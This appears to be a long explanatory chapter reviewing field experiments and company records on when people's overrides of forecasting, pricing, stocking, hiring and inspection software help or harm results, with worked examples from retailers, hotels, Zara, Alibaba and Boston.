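*Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction* (Revilla, Saenz and colleagues, 2023) studied how a multinational maker of consumer goods forecast orders from a large Chinese online retailer. Its findings point nearly the opposite way from the car-parts results, which might lead a company to leave new products to people and old ones to software.

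The company made its forecasts in six steps. The two main ones were estimating the retailer's share of national demand and deciding how much weight to give the retailer's own forecast. The researchers randomly assigned 1,888 products to three arrangements for 50 weeks. With "automation" (873 products), nobody could intervene. With "adjustable automation" (746), forecasters could change the two main steps. With "augmentation" (269), the study's term for the highest level of human involvement, forecasters worked with the software on all six steps. That group was smaller because its products took the 15 forecasters much more time.

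The table gives average forecast errors, where lower is better. The two horizons use different error measures, so only errors in the same row are comparable. New products are those launched less than six months earlier.

| Products and horizon | Automation | Two steps open to people | All six steps open to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, 2 weeks ahead | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.99 |
| New, 13 weeks ahead | 1.05 | 0.92 | 2.23 |
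| Established, 2 weeks ahead | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| Established, 13 weeks ahead | 1.59 | 1.35 | 0.78 |

Heavy human involvement more than doubled the errors on new products but halved them on long-range forecasts for established ones. For forecasts of established products two weeks ahead, changing two of the six steps was best, and changing all six was no better than changing none.

Revilla and colleagues argue that people see patterns in noise when a product has little history, but can recognise an unusual event when the product is established. They also argue that people pay less attention to last week's sales when forecasting further ahead. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't measure what the forecasters were thinking.

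The findings on new products may conflict because the people involved had access to different information. The merchants in the 2025 car-parts experiment could ask suppliers about sales that weren't in their own software's data. In the Chinese case, the software already received the retailer's demand signals and planned promotions, so the forecasters may have had less to add. Measuring accuracy instead of profit doesn't explain the conflict, because the car-parts merchants also made forecasts for new parts much more accurate. If access to information is the reason, a company should ask whether its people have a source of news about new products before it gives them the final say.

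The evidence from China is also less solid than you would expect from the number of products. Revilla and colleagues analysed only the last of the 50 weeks, which fell in April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic. About 27% of all products were new. If the same was true of the group with the most human involvement, that group's results for new products come from only about 70 items.

### Salespeople, lenders and store managers

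Some field experiments test how people and software work together without isolating the value of an override. According to Huelden and colleagues, Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer (2023) built an automated version of salespeople from the prices they had quoted to other businesses, and its recommendations increased profits in a field experiment. This measures the benefit of offering the recommendations, but not whether the salespeople gained or lost money when they departed from them. Because the software learned from the salespeople's own decisions, its advantage may come from applying their usual judgement more consistently, as Grove and Meehl would have expected.

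Wang and colleagues (2025) compared loan evaluators alone, an algorithm alone and the two together. According to the *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, the two together did better than either alone (synergy) in all four versions of the experiment. The versions differed in how much information the decision required and whether the evaluators saw the algorithm's reasons. The evaluators added most when they used inconsistencies in the algorithm's advice as a reason to override it. So even without private information, a person may have good grounds to override a recommendation that shows signs of a mistake.

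The comparison with the algorithm alone serves the same purpose as blocking all overrides. But a lender that rejects an application never learns whether the customer would have repaid, a problem that doesn't arise with spare parts. As with the biopsies described earlier, the outcomes of the approved cases can mislead us about who was right.

Managers can also override the timing of orders. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022) describes another field experiment, in which store managers delayed orders that the software recommended and rushed to place orders that it didn't. A trial that compared only order sizes would miss these overrides, even though an order of the right size can leave a shelf empty if it arrives late.

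The table compares the experiments by what people could change and what the researchers assigned at random.

| Study | Setting | What people could change | What varied | Outcome | What the effect depended on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kesavan and Kushwaha | Car parts | Whether to keep a part flagged for removal | Whether the override took effect, by store | Overrides lowered profit by 5.77% | Life cycle: gain on new parts, loss on older ones |
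| Kesavan and colleagues | Car parts | Forecast used by the algorithm | Whether people could change it, by part | Changes raised profit by 4.92% | Gross profit, life cycle and supplier size |
| Huelden and colleagues, pilot | Zalando, worse half of overrides | Discount | Whether the override took effect | Blocking raised profit by 237% | Predicted effect on the margin |
| Huelden and colleagues, main experiment | Zalando, whole range | Discount | Whether the override took effect | Blocking cut revenue by 38% on affected products, no clear effect on profit | Predicted effect on the margin |
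| Revilla and colleagues | Consumer goods in China | None, two or six forecasting steps | Level of human involvement, by product | From half to more than double the error of automation | Age of product and forecast horizon |
| Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer | Business-to-business prices | Price quoted | Recommendations, not overrides | Recommendations raised profit | – |
| Wang and colleagues | Loan applications | Loan decision | Information and explanations | Together better than either alone | Use of inconsistencies in the algorithm's advice |

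## What company records of overrides show

Few companies block overrides at random to test their effect, but many record what the software forecast, what the planner changed it to and what sold. These records cover ordinary working decisions, sometimes millions of them. They can show whether planners made the forecasts more accurate and which kinds of change helped, though they are easier to misread than the results of an experiment.

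### Calculating forecast value added

A company calculates forecast value added by subtracting the planner's error from the system's. The table shows this calculation for three products at an invented maker of cleaning products. The soap figures come from *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007), which uses them to illustrate a change in the wrong direction.

| Product | System's forecast | Planner's forecast | Sales | System's error | Planner's error | Value added |
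|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soap | 600 | 650 | 580 | 20 | 70 | −50 |
| Bleach | 600 | 450 | 400 | 200 | 50 | 150 |
| Polish | 600 | 610 | 640 | 40 | 30 | 10 |

The planner cut the average error from about 87 units to 50, a value added of about 37. Two of the three changes helped, but nearly all of the gain came from the change to the bleach forecast. Without that change, the planner would have made the forecasts worse by 20 units on average. So the share of changes that help can be a poor measure of how much the changes improve accuracy overall.

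A change improves a forecast only if it goes in the right direction and is less than twice as large as it should have been. The polish forecast needed to rise by 40, so any increase below 80 would have helped. A planner who correctly expects a promotion to raise sales can still make the forecast worse by raising it too much.

Researchers usually divide each error by actual sales to compare products that sell in very different quantities. This makes an override that raises the forecast too far look worse than one that cuts it too far by the same number of units. If the forecast is 100 and sales are 50, the error is 100%, but if the forecast is 50 and sales are 100, the error is 50%.

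When a forecast passes through several departments, a company can score each department's changes separately, as Doherty (2024) explains in a critique of the method. For example, it might find that its planners improve the forecast and its sales team then undoes the improvement.

### Two ways to misread the records

Planners often choose to change difficult forecasts, so comparing the errors of changed and unchanged forecasts can make their changes look harmful. *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006) gives figures for three manufacturers. Planners reduced the software's median error from 20.2% to 17.6% on the forecasts they raised, and from 20.7% to 15.7% on those they lowered. Both groups still had larger errors than the forecasts planners left alone, which had a median error of 13.6%.

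Comparing the two forecasts for the same product avoids that mistake, but it covers only the changes planners chose to make, so it can't show what would happen if they had to make more or larger changes. If a planner's largest changes turn out best, that's probably because the planner makes large changes only with good information, which doubling all the small changes wouldn't supply.

A decision can also change the sales figure that the company later uses to judge it. In the earlier example, the software proposed 120 chilled meals, but the manager ordered 100 and sold them all. Even if customers wanted 120, the records show an error of 20 for the software and none for the manager. An increase can also look right when it was too large, if the store cuts the price to clear the extra stock. Keeping spare stock reduces the problem of unrecorded demand, because the store can then sell more than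 it forecast. A company can also exclude days when the product sold out or its price changed from the comparison.

Prices are especially hard to judge because they respond to demand as well as affecting it. Hotels charge more on popular weekends, so a simple comparison of prices and bookings might wrongly suggest that high prices attract guests. *Demand Estimation Using Managerial Responses to Automated Price Recommendations* avoids this problem by using managers' delays in responding to recommended prices to estimate how price affects bookings. When a manager takes several days to act on a recommendation, the room stays at the old price for reasons that have little to do with demand.

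### Size and direction at four companies

The best-known study of such records, *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009), compared more than 60,000 forecasts with outcomes at four companies. On average, planners' changes improved accuracy at three of the companies. Larger changes tended to improve accuracy more, while smaller ones often reduced it. Upward changes were much less likely to help than downward ones.

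The companies were a national retailer and manufacturers of medicines, food and household cleaning products, all British. Their software based its forecasts on past sales, mostly using variants of exponential smoothing, a weighted average that gives recent periods more weight. Staff from sales, marketing, production and forecasting then met to review the forecasts alongside promotion plans and customer news. At the medicines company, these reviews took 17 meetings and about 80 hours of staff time a month. The manufacturers changed between 61% and 92% of their forecasts, and the retailer changed between 8% and 14%.

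The table shows the manufacturers' results from the 2006 working paper. It divides the upward changes and the downward changes each into a smaller and a larger half, based on the size of the change as a percentage of the software's forecast.

| | Forecasts raised | Forecasts lowered |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, smaller changes | 55% | 63% |
| Right direction, larger changes | 74% | 79% |
| Average error, before and after | 29.1% → 39.6% | 46.9% → 26.6% |
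| Median error, before and after | 20.2% → 17.6% | 20.7% → 15.7% |

Fildes and Goodwin think that large changes do better because a planner who doubles a forecast may have to explain it to senior managers, and so wants solid evidence first. Planners seemed to make many of the small changes to show that they were doing their job. A consultant told the researchers that people in review meetings change more of the forecasts they see early on and accept the later ones with little scrutiny. In a later talk, Fildes and Goodwin noted that a large error in the previous forecast can also lead planners to change the next one, even though the error may have been due to chance.

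The researchers blame the poor record of increases to forecasts on optimism, which colleagues in sales and marketing encourage. At the manufacturers, 34% of increases were in the wrong direction and another 32% went too far, compared with 28% and 25% of cuts. The researchers also checked whether planners had only got the month wrong, so that a promotion's effect arrived late. If so, planners who made a mistake one month should seldom have been wrong the next. But a third of the changes that followed a mistake were also in the wrong direction, and among increases it was 43%.

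The typical increase to a forecast wasn't harmful. After increases, the median error fell but the average error rose, which suggests that a minority of very bad increases caused most of the harm. Dividing errors by actual sales exaggerates that harm. The published figures imply that at least about 50% of increases and 59% of cuts improved the forecast.

Fildes and Goodwin calculate that the manufacturers' planners reduced the average error by 3.6 percentage points, but would have reduced it by more than 20 if the companies had banned them from raising forecasts. The two numbers appear to cover different forecasts. In the 2006 data, 3.6 is the average gain over all 7,405 changed forecasts, while 20 is the average gain over only the 3,392 that planners lowered. Averaged over all 7,405, the gain with a ban would have been about 9.3 points. That is still a big improvement, but a company that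 never raised a forecast would run short of stock whenever it held a promotion that wasn't in the software's data.

When the retailer's staff raised the software's forecasts, the average error rose from 32% to 65%, and 83% of the increases were too large or in the wrong direction. The researchers eventually discovered that the staff weren't trying to predict sales. They wanted enough stock to cover all but extreme demand, so if the software forecast 500 units, they might enter 550. As with the critical fractile earlier, a number that is too high as a forecast may be about right as an order. But the staff had never worked out what risk of running out was acceptable, and they called the result a "forecast", so a colleague could easily have added extra stock a second time.

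The retailer's software also forecast poorly. Repeating last week's sales would have been more accurate, both for the products whose forecasts staff changed and for those they left alone. When staff lowered a forecast, they cut the average error from 40.9% to 28.5%, but repeating last week's sales would have given 24.5%. Positive value added may therefore show only that the software is poor. A company that wants to know whether its planners' changes are worth the time they take should compare the planners' forecasts with the best cheap forecast it could have used, not just with the one it bought.

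### When the software knows about the promotion

Planners' overrides were easier to justify when the software used only past sales, because any planner with a promotion calendar had information the software lacked. Newer systems also use prices, promotions and weather, and the language models that Baek and colleagues tested can use product descriptions too. If planners added value mainly through such information, that value should shrink as the software is given it.

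Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six earlier studies and analysed them in the same way. Planners' changes typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of products, with some variation between data sets. A case study of another supply-chain company, described in SAS's *The difficult step in effecting forecasting process change (1 of 2)* (2020), found similarly that 51.3% of changes improved accuracy, and fewer than 45% of the smallest ones did. SAS sells forecasting software, but the figures come from Fildes and Goodwin.

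A much larger study, *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting* (Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl, 2022), examined planners' changes to an AI system's demand forecasts at a major European grocery retailer. The data covered 30 million forecasts, each for one product in one store on one day. Planners changed about 5% of them, or roughly 1.5 million, according to *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI*, a summary from KLU, the university where two of the researchers worked. Only half the changes helped, and on average they didn't improve accuracy.

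A product's price, freshness and discounts strongly influenced how often planners changed the AI's forecast. For example, they were more likely to change it for a very expensive product. Focusing on expensive products is a sensible use of limited time, but a high price doesn't mean that the planner has information the AI lacks.

Large increases, such as doubling the AI's forecast, were common but often wrong. This seems to conflict with the four-company study, where large changes did best. One likely reason is that this AI had already allowed for discounts and weather, and planners allowed for them again. If a product normally sells 100 units and a discount adds 50, the AI forecasts 150. A planner who forgets that the forecast already includes the discount will add another 50 and forecast 200. The British companies' software generally left that adjustment to the planner. The grocery planners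 may also have wanted extra stock to avoid empty shelves, in which case their increases shouldn't be judged on accuracy. Cuts were rarer and more accurate, as they were at the British manufacturers, although some may look accurate only because the store then sold out.

Planners did much better when they knew something the AI had no data on, such as a local event or a competitor's actions. More than 70% of the changes they made for such reasons improved the forecast. If these were a fifth of all changes, only about 45% of the others can have improved it, since the overall rate was 50%. The retailer would then have gained accuracy, and saved a lot of work, by asking planners not to make those other changes.

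To apply such a rule, a company has to know why its planners made each change. Fildes and Goodwin surveyed 149 forecasters, mostly American, and 69% said their companies recorded the reasons. But none of the four companies the researchers observed in person did so effectively.

### Knowledge and pressure at a car-parts retailer

Planners can also make bad changes even when they know what the forecast should be. *Human in the Loop* (Choi, Forker and colleagues, 2022) studied a retailer that supplies nearly half a million different car parts. An average store has room for about 25,000 of them. Software recommends what each store should stock, and a few managers can override it.

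In the one product category the researchers studied, managers overrode 48% of the recommendations. According to their article in FM magazine, managers made the right decision 53% of the time, missed a useful override about 10% of the time and overrode when they probably shouldn't have 38% of the time (the figures add up to 101% because of rounding).

| | Right decision | Wrong decision |
|---|---|---|
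| Followed the software | 43% | 10% |
| Overrode the software | 10% | 38% |

Only about one override in five was therefore right. Assuming the software was right whenever overriding it was a mistake, always following it would have produced the right decision in about 81% of cases instead of 53%. These figures count every decision equally, so the good overrides could still have gained more money than the bad ones lost. Judging whether a store was wrong to drop a part also requires an estimate of how many it would have sold.

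Managers' judgement did improve stocking decisions when the software had little useful information, such as for new parts or parts with volatile demand. The result for new parts agrees with the randomised experiments on car parts described earlier. The evidence on uncertainty is mixed, because Revilla and colleagues found that people helped most when uncertainty was low.

Managers barely varied how often they overrode the software, despite the article's praise for how well they chose when to do it. The odds of an override were 10% higher for a brand-new part than for a five-year-old one. If managers overrode 48% of recommendations for five-year-old parts, they overrode about 50% for new ones. The odds were only about 6% higher for parts with volatile demand than for those with steady demand. Managers who were good at recognising where the software did poorly would have accepted far more of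 its recommendations for old parts with steady demand.

Some of the bad overrides came from pressure on managers. The retailer supplies both its own stores and independently owned ones. Managers overrode the software equally often for both, but downward overrides, which stocked less than the software recommended, made up 7% of overrides in the company's own stores and 37% in independent stores. These decisions were worse on the whole, because managers often left out parts that would probably have sold.

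Private information is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The same small group of managers used the same software for both kinds of store, and it would be odd if what they knew gave them reason to lower the software's figures so much more often for independent stores. Independent stores may differ in other ways, such as size or customers, but the managers reported that independent owners were more careful with cash and saw the software as a ploy to sell them more parts.

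The owners may have had good reason to ask for overrides, because they lose money on parts they have bought that never sell, while the retailer has already made its sale. An override can therefore make the forecast less accurate and still benefit the owner who asked for it. The researchers suggest changing the contract, for example by supplying parts on consignment, so that the owner pays for a part only once it has sold.

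Supermarkets show signs of the same problem. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* analysed 19,417 product-store combinations in one chain and found that store managers consistently changed the software's suggested orders. According to the paper, managers may do this when their own incentives differ from the system's aim of minimising costs. A company that looks only at forecast error might train these managers when it should change their bonuses.

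### Hotel managers who seldom changed the price

Hotel managers in one study usually left a price unchanged when their software recommended a new one, rather than accepting the recommendation or choosing a different price themselves. *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations* (Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner, 2023) uses about 14 months of records from nine hotels that pay an outside company for price recommendations. The hotels are family businesses with about 50 rooms each, and their managers have many other duties. The recommended price for a given room and date changed about once a week, but managers changed the actual price only about once every 35 days.

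When managers changed a price, they matched the recommendation exactly in about 67% of cases. The share was 84% when the previous price had also matched the recommendation. Managers did nothing on most days, and both figures leave those days out, which could make adherence look fairly high. A company that measures adherence only among people who responded will miss this inaction.

Managers were more likely to change a price when the recommendation had changed a lot. They changed the price on fewer than 1% of days when the recommendation hadn't moved since the last update, but on more than 11% of days when it had moved by more than 10%. When they changed the price after a move that large, they copied the recommendation exactly 95% of the time. People in a hurry would behave like this, because accepting a recommendation takes one click, while setting a different price means opening another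 screen and typing it in.

When managers typed in their own price, they moved it by only about 0.72% for each 1% change in the recommendation. Garcia and colleagues think that the software company exaggerates its recommendations to get busy managers to act, and that managers allow for this. The researchers estimate the exaggeration at 20%, so if the best price rose by €10, the software would recommend an increase of €12. A simpler calculation gives 39%, but it doesn't account for the fact that managers set their own price mainly when they disagree with the software.

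Garcia and colleagues couldn't see inside the pricing software, so they inferred how much it exaggerated from how managers responded, assuming that managers judged the exaggeration correctly. But managers who trusted their own judgment too much would also move only part of the way towards a recommendation that wasn't exaggerated, as people do in laboratory experiments.

In the researchers' model, the managers reduced the expected loss from wrong prices by only 1 to 2% compared with never changing a price. Letting the software set prices would have reduced it by 4 to 36%, depending on the hotel. About 80% of the software's extra gain over the managers came from changing prices more often, and the rest came equally from removing the exaggeration and from saving managers the effort of working out a price.

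No hotel let the software set prices on its own, so these gains are calculated rather than observed. Garcia and colleagues estimate that managers had potentially very precise information but rarely found the time to use it, which suggests that their judgement wasn't the main problem. A hotel could perhaps keep most of the gain by letting the software change prices automatically and having the manager step in only when they have something to add.

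### The strongest cases for and against discretion

The best evidence in these records for letting people override comes from cases where planners at the British manufacturers lowered the software's forecasts. Across 3,392 of these cuts, the average error fell from 46.9% to 26.6%. Repeating the previous month's sales would have given an error of about 41%, so the planners were doing more than making up for bad software. A salesperson who hears that a big customer is about to drop a product knows something that can't be learned from past sales. Some of the gain may be an illusion, if lower forecasts led the company to make too little and so limited what it could sell. But such shortages would have to be very common to account for a 20-point reduction.

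The strongest case against discretion comes from hiring. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that recruit for similar low-skilled service jobs, comparable to data entry or call-centre work. The firms introduced an online test that rates applicants green (best), yellow or red (worst). Recruiters saw the rating but could hire whomever they liked. The firms wanted workers who would stay longer, because the first weeks of each job were spent in paid training and half of the workers whose jobs had ended had stayed 99 days or less.

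The firms introduced the test in different places at different times, so the researchers could compare workers hired with and without it. They found that the test lengthened employment by about a quarter, which counts as augmentation. They then asked whether recruiters improved on the test when they overrode it.

Each hire counted as one exception for every better-rated applicant the recruiter passed over. Suppose ten green applicants and ten lower-rated yellow applicants compete for five jobs, and the recruiter hires four greens and one yellow. The yellow hire counts as six exceptions because six greens didn't get a job. Hiring five yellows would have produced the maximum of 50 exceptions, so this recruiter's exception rate is 6 out of 50, or 12%. The actual average across 445 recruiters and 91,000 hires was 22%.

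Recruiters who made more exceptions to the test's recommendations made worse hires. Among recruiters at the same location with similar applicants, an exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with employment about 6% shorter. If recruiters had made exceptions only when they knew something useful, those who made more of them should have made better hires. The test also lengthened employment by about 26% at a location with an average exception rate, but by only about 9% at one whose rate was a standard deviation higher.

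Recruiters choose when to make exceptions, which could distort this result. The records also leave out job offers, so a recruiter who hired a yellow applicant after every green had turned the job down would appear to have made an exception. But the result held in cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this is less likely. The researchers also compared applicants who were passed over and hired in a later month with those hired ahead of them. Passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than reds hired ahead of them, and passed-over yellows stayed about 12% longer than such reds. Passed-over greens also stayed about 4% longer than yellows hired ahead of them, though that difference could be due to chance.

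In the six firms that measured output per hour, recruiters who made more exceptions didn't hire more productive people, so the researchers found no sign that recruiters had accepted shorter stays in exchange for faster workers. Recruiters generally didn't supervise the people they hired, so they had little opportunity to influence whether their choices succeeded.

This evidence counts heavily against discretion because the recruiters could draw on interviews and CVs, which the test didn't include. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that bias or mistaken judgement often outweighed whatever the recruiters had learned. They don't claim that every exception was bad, and a firm might do better to limit exceptions than to ban them. They also warn that a ban could demoralise managers, and that human judgement may be worth more in skilled jobs or where people work in teams.

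The manufacturers' planners and the recruiters probably had different kinds of private information. A cancelled order has an obvious effect on next month's sales, but a good impression in an interview is much weaker evidence that someone will stay in a call centre for a year. Neither set of records includes the reasons for individual overrides, so this explanation is untested. To check it, an employer could have recruiters write down what they know about an applicant that the test doesn't measure, before they hire against the rating. The employer could then compare how long those hires stay with how long the passed-over applicants stay if they are hired later.

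## Field experiments on getting recommendations followed

The hotel managers described earlier missed most of what their pricing software could have earned because they rarely acted on its recommendations. A company in that position can automate the decision, or leave it with staff and change the recommendation or the screen that displays it. Several companies and a city government have tried the second approach, mostly with software that had already done well in simulations or trials.

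Adherence alone is a poor measure of whether such a change worked, so an experiment has to measure results too. Suppose a store manager orders 100 meals every Friday, whatever the software recommends. Adherence is zero if the software recommends 120 meals and 100% if it recommends 100, but the store sells the same number either way.

### Box sizes at Alibaba

In the warehouses of Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, software chooses the box for each order and the sequence in which packers should pack the items. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that packers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) explains that packers could fit some orders into smaller boxes than the software chose, because it didn't account for items that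 fold or compress. In other cases, packers took a larger box because they couldn't carry out a complicated packing plan or didn't want to.

Sun and colleagues used machine learning to predict which packages packers would move to a larger box, and adjusted the instructions for those packages in advance. Alibaba randomly assigned orders to the new algorithm or the original one. The new algorithm reduced the share of targeted packages that packers moved to a larger box from 29.5% to 23.8%, and reduced average packing time for targeted packages by 4.5%. Miller (2020), in *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making*, puts the potential saving at more than $2.6 million a year.

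The packing time is better evidence of a gain than the switching rate. If the software prescribes the larger box from the start, a packer who would have taken it anyway now counts as following instructions, so the switching rate falls even though the packer uses the same box. But that packer no longer wastes time on a box that is too tight. Under the old instructions, packers kept the original box for about 70% of the targeted packages, so prescribing larger boxes could use more cardboard, which would offset part of the saving. The 4.5% fall in packing time covers only targeted packages. If these made up a tenth of the warehouse's work, total packing time would fall by less than half a per cent.

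### Drinks machines in Tokyo

For *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?*, Kawaguchi (2019) worked with a company that runs drinks vending machines in the Tokyo area. Each week an algorithm chose which drinks each machine should stock, then used that week's sales to improve its estimates. It was designed to experiment, because no one knows how well a new tea sells until some machines have stocked it for a while. The algorithm raised revenue in simulations. But according to a summary by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2023), it failed to raise revenue in the field experiment because workers, on average, didn't follow it.

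The workers had a financial incentive to increase sales, but they said following the advice meant too much extra work, according to an earlier summary (HKUST, 2022). The incentive may also have been poorly suited to an algorithm that experiments. Suppose testing a new tea loses ¥1,000 in sales at one machine and has a one-in-four chance of revealing a drink that would earn an extra ¥200 at each of 50 machines. The company's expected gain is ¥2,500, which is more than the ¥1,000 it loses. A worker who runs the test but looks after only five of those machines would lose ¥1,000 in sales for an expected gain of ¥250.

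Kawaguchi also asked workers to predict sales of new products, and used their predictions as the algorithm's starting estimates. If a worker expects a tea to sell 40 bottles a week and the algorithm would otherwise have assumed 20, the tea gets into machines sooner. Actual sales then gradually outweigh the worker's guess. Workers followed this version slightly more than the ordinary advice. High performers had been especially likely to ignore the ordinary advice, but they were more likely than others to follow advice that included their own forecasts.

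Being consulted may have made these workers trust the algorithm, or the advice may have moved closer to what they already wanted to stock. To separate these explanations, the company could ask all its workers for forecasts but feed only a random half of those forecasts into the algorithm.

Workers who adopted the advice tended not to use it at the busiest machines. An adherence rate that counts every machine equally can therefore exaggerate the algorithm's influence. If workers follow the advice at half the machines, but those machines bring in a fifth of sales, the algorithm affects only that fifth.

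The evidence on who follows the advice is weaker because it doesn't come from random assignment. Kawaguchi's 2019 draft links volatile sales to higher adherence, but HKUST's 2023 summary links them to lower adherence.

### Recommendations for people who follow some of them

While Sun and Kawaguchi tried to raise adherence, Grand-Clément and Pauphilet take it as given and ask what the software should recommend. In their model, a person follows each recommendation with probability θ and otherwise keeps to their old practice. Most optimisation software is in effect designed for θ = 1, or full adherence. They prove that even rare departures from a plan designed this way can leave an organisation far worse off than if people had always followed the plan or always kept to the old practice.

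This can happen when one step of a plan pays off only if the next one follows. In an invented example, a store earns 100 a week from its old practice. The software's best plan is to order extra meals on Tuesday and cut the price on Friday to sell them, which earns 140. If the manager orders the extra meals but doesn't cut the price, many go to waste and the store earns 40. If the manager skips the extra order, the software sees the normal stock level, recommends no price cut, and the store earns 100 as usual. Average earnings are then

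(1 − θ) × 100 + θ × [θ × 140 + (1 − θ) × 40]

The software could instead recommend a slightly larger order that needs no price cut and earns 110.

| Adherence (θ) | Extra order, then price cut | Slightly larger order |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100 |
| 30% | 91 | 103 |
| 50% | 95 | 105 |
| 70% | 107 | 107 |
| 90% | 127 | 109 |
| 100% | 140 | 110 |

A manager who follows half of the recommendations earns less with the ambitious plan than with no software. The company should recommend the modest order if adherence is below 70% and the ambitious plan if it is higher. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that, in general, the best recommendation stays the same over a range of adherence and then switches at a threshold. If the software always makes the best recommendation for the actual level of adherence, results are never worse than under the old practice and never decline as adherence rises.

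To use this method, a company has to know what its staff would do without the software and how often they follow its advice. The basic model also assumes θ is the same for every decision, which wouldn't fit workers who follow advice mainly at quiet machines. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet extend the model to adherence that varies with the situation, but they tested the extension in simulations, not in a workplace. They advise companies to check how any recommendation system would perform at lower adherence before introducing it.

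### One tip instead of many recommendations

Software can also give people a single rule to remember. *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri, 2021) tested this in an online game rather than a workplace. Players ran a virtual kitchen and tried to finish a set of food orders as quickly as possible by assigning tasks to three workers with different skills. The game is hard because the best choice is sometimes to leave a worker idle until a more suitable task comes up.

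The researchers trained a neural network to play well and compared its choices with records of human play. They then looked for the single if-then rule that would help players most if they otherwise played as before. This rule may not correct the most common mistake, because a mistake that loses one second and happens 50 times matters less than one that loses 20 seconds and happens five times.

In randomised experiments, players who saw the tip did better than players who saw no tip or one the researchers had derived by simpler methods. As they gained experience, the players who saw the tip also improved in ways that went beyond following it, so a count of how often they followed it would miss part of its benefit.

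A tip is useful when people keep making the same serious mistake. It would be less useful for the chilled-meals order, where the right quantity changes every Friday.

### A revenue figure that managers could interpret

In a controlled field test in Belgium and Ireland in 2008, pricing software raised the fashion retailer Zara's revenue from clearance sales by about 6%, according to *Clearance pricing optimization for a fast-fashion retailer*. Zara then introduced the software worldwide but let each country's manager make the final pricing decisions. It paid these managers in proportion to revenue and expected them to follow the software's recommendations.

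Managers often didn't follow the pricing software's recommendations during Zara's winter 2010 sale. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, report that managers accepted 61% of recommended prices in countries where Zara owned the stores and 46% in franchise countries. The software's median recommendation was to leave the price unchanged that week, while the managers' median decision was to cut it by about 20%.

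Before the software arrived, the managers usually cut a price if the stock wouldn't sell out by the end of the sale, and they seem to have kept doing so. But selling everything doesn't always bring in the most money. A store with 100 coats left earns €4,000 if it sells 80 at €50, but €3,500 if it sells all 100 at €35. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca found that managers were about 0.9 percentage points more likely to reject a recommendation for each extra week the stock would last.

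Zara changed the screen twice to try to shift managers' attention from stock to revenue. In summer 2011 it added a score showing revenue so far as a percentage of what the opening stock would have earned at full price. A manager who started with €1 million of clothes and had taken €450,000 would see 45. Franchise managers' adherence to the recommendations didn't detectably change. In summer 2012 Zara added the manager's own score from the same week a year earlier for comparison. Adherence in franchise countries then rose by about 9.5 percentage points compared with countries where Zara owned the stores.

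Zara changed every manager's screen at once instead of randomising who got the change. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca used the managers of Zara's own stores for comparison because those managers had helped to develop the software. Anything else that mainly affected the franchises in 2012 could explain part of the rise.

Adherence rose most, by 15.3 points, among the quarter of franchise managers with the lowest adherence initially, and fell by 4.7 points among the quarter with the highest. Some of this convergence would probably have happened anyway, because people with unusually low or high adherence in one period tend to be closer to the average in the next.

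The evidence on revenue is much weaker. Zara's revenue score was higher overall in the winter 2013 sale than in winter 2010, but the clothes, the economy and the managers' experience with the software had also changed. The 2008 test makes it plausible that higher adherence raised revenue, but nobody has measured by how much.

### Restaurant inspections in Boston

Following an algorithm can also mean giving up the choice of what to work on. *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* (Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, 2024) studied a city whose health inspectors chose which restaurants to visit. An early draft, *How Does Compliance Affect the Returns to Algorithms?* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2019), identifies the city as Boston.

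In February and March 2016, Boston compared three ways of choosing restaurants to inspect. Inspectors ranked the restaurants in their own areas. A simple algorithm ranked restaurants by their average number of past violations. A more sophisticated algorithm averaged the predictions of many decision trees and also used data from the review site Yelp. The city combined the top choices into one list per inspector, in random order, and asked inspectors to work down it. The city told them that data had guided some of the choices but didn't mention algorithms.

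The table uses figures from a later draft, *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2022). The table covers restaurants that at least one method ranked in its top 20. Each violation scores one, two or five points, depending on its severity.

| Ranked in the top 20 by | Restaurants | Inspected | Average violation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors only | 293 | 58% | 6.8 |
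| Sophisticated algorithm only | 108 | 27% | 11.8 |
| Simple algorithm only | 97 | 29% | 11.7 |
| More than one method | 176 | 30% | 14.5 |

The algorithms were much better than the inspectors at finding restaurants with violations, and the Yelp data made no detectable difference. But inspectors were only about half as likely to visit the algorithms' choices as their own.

By a rough estimate from these figures, the inspectors' discretion eliminated about half of the combined lists' potential gain. The restaurants they visited averaged 9.2 points. If they had visited all four groups at the same rate, as the random order was meant to ensure, the average would have been about 10.3. In the 2019 draft, restaurants on the inspectors' own lists, including some that an algorithm had also chosen, averaged 8.2. The combined lists could therefore have added about 2.1 points per visit but added only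 about 1.0. This estimate assumes that the restaurants inspectors skipped were as bad as those they visited in the same group, which is unknown. Violation records also partly reflect how strict earlier inspectors were.

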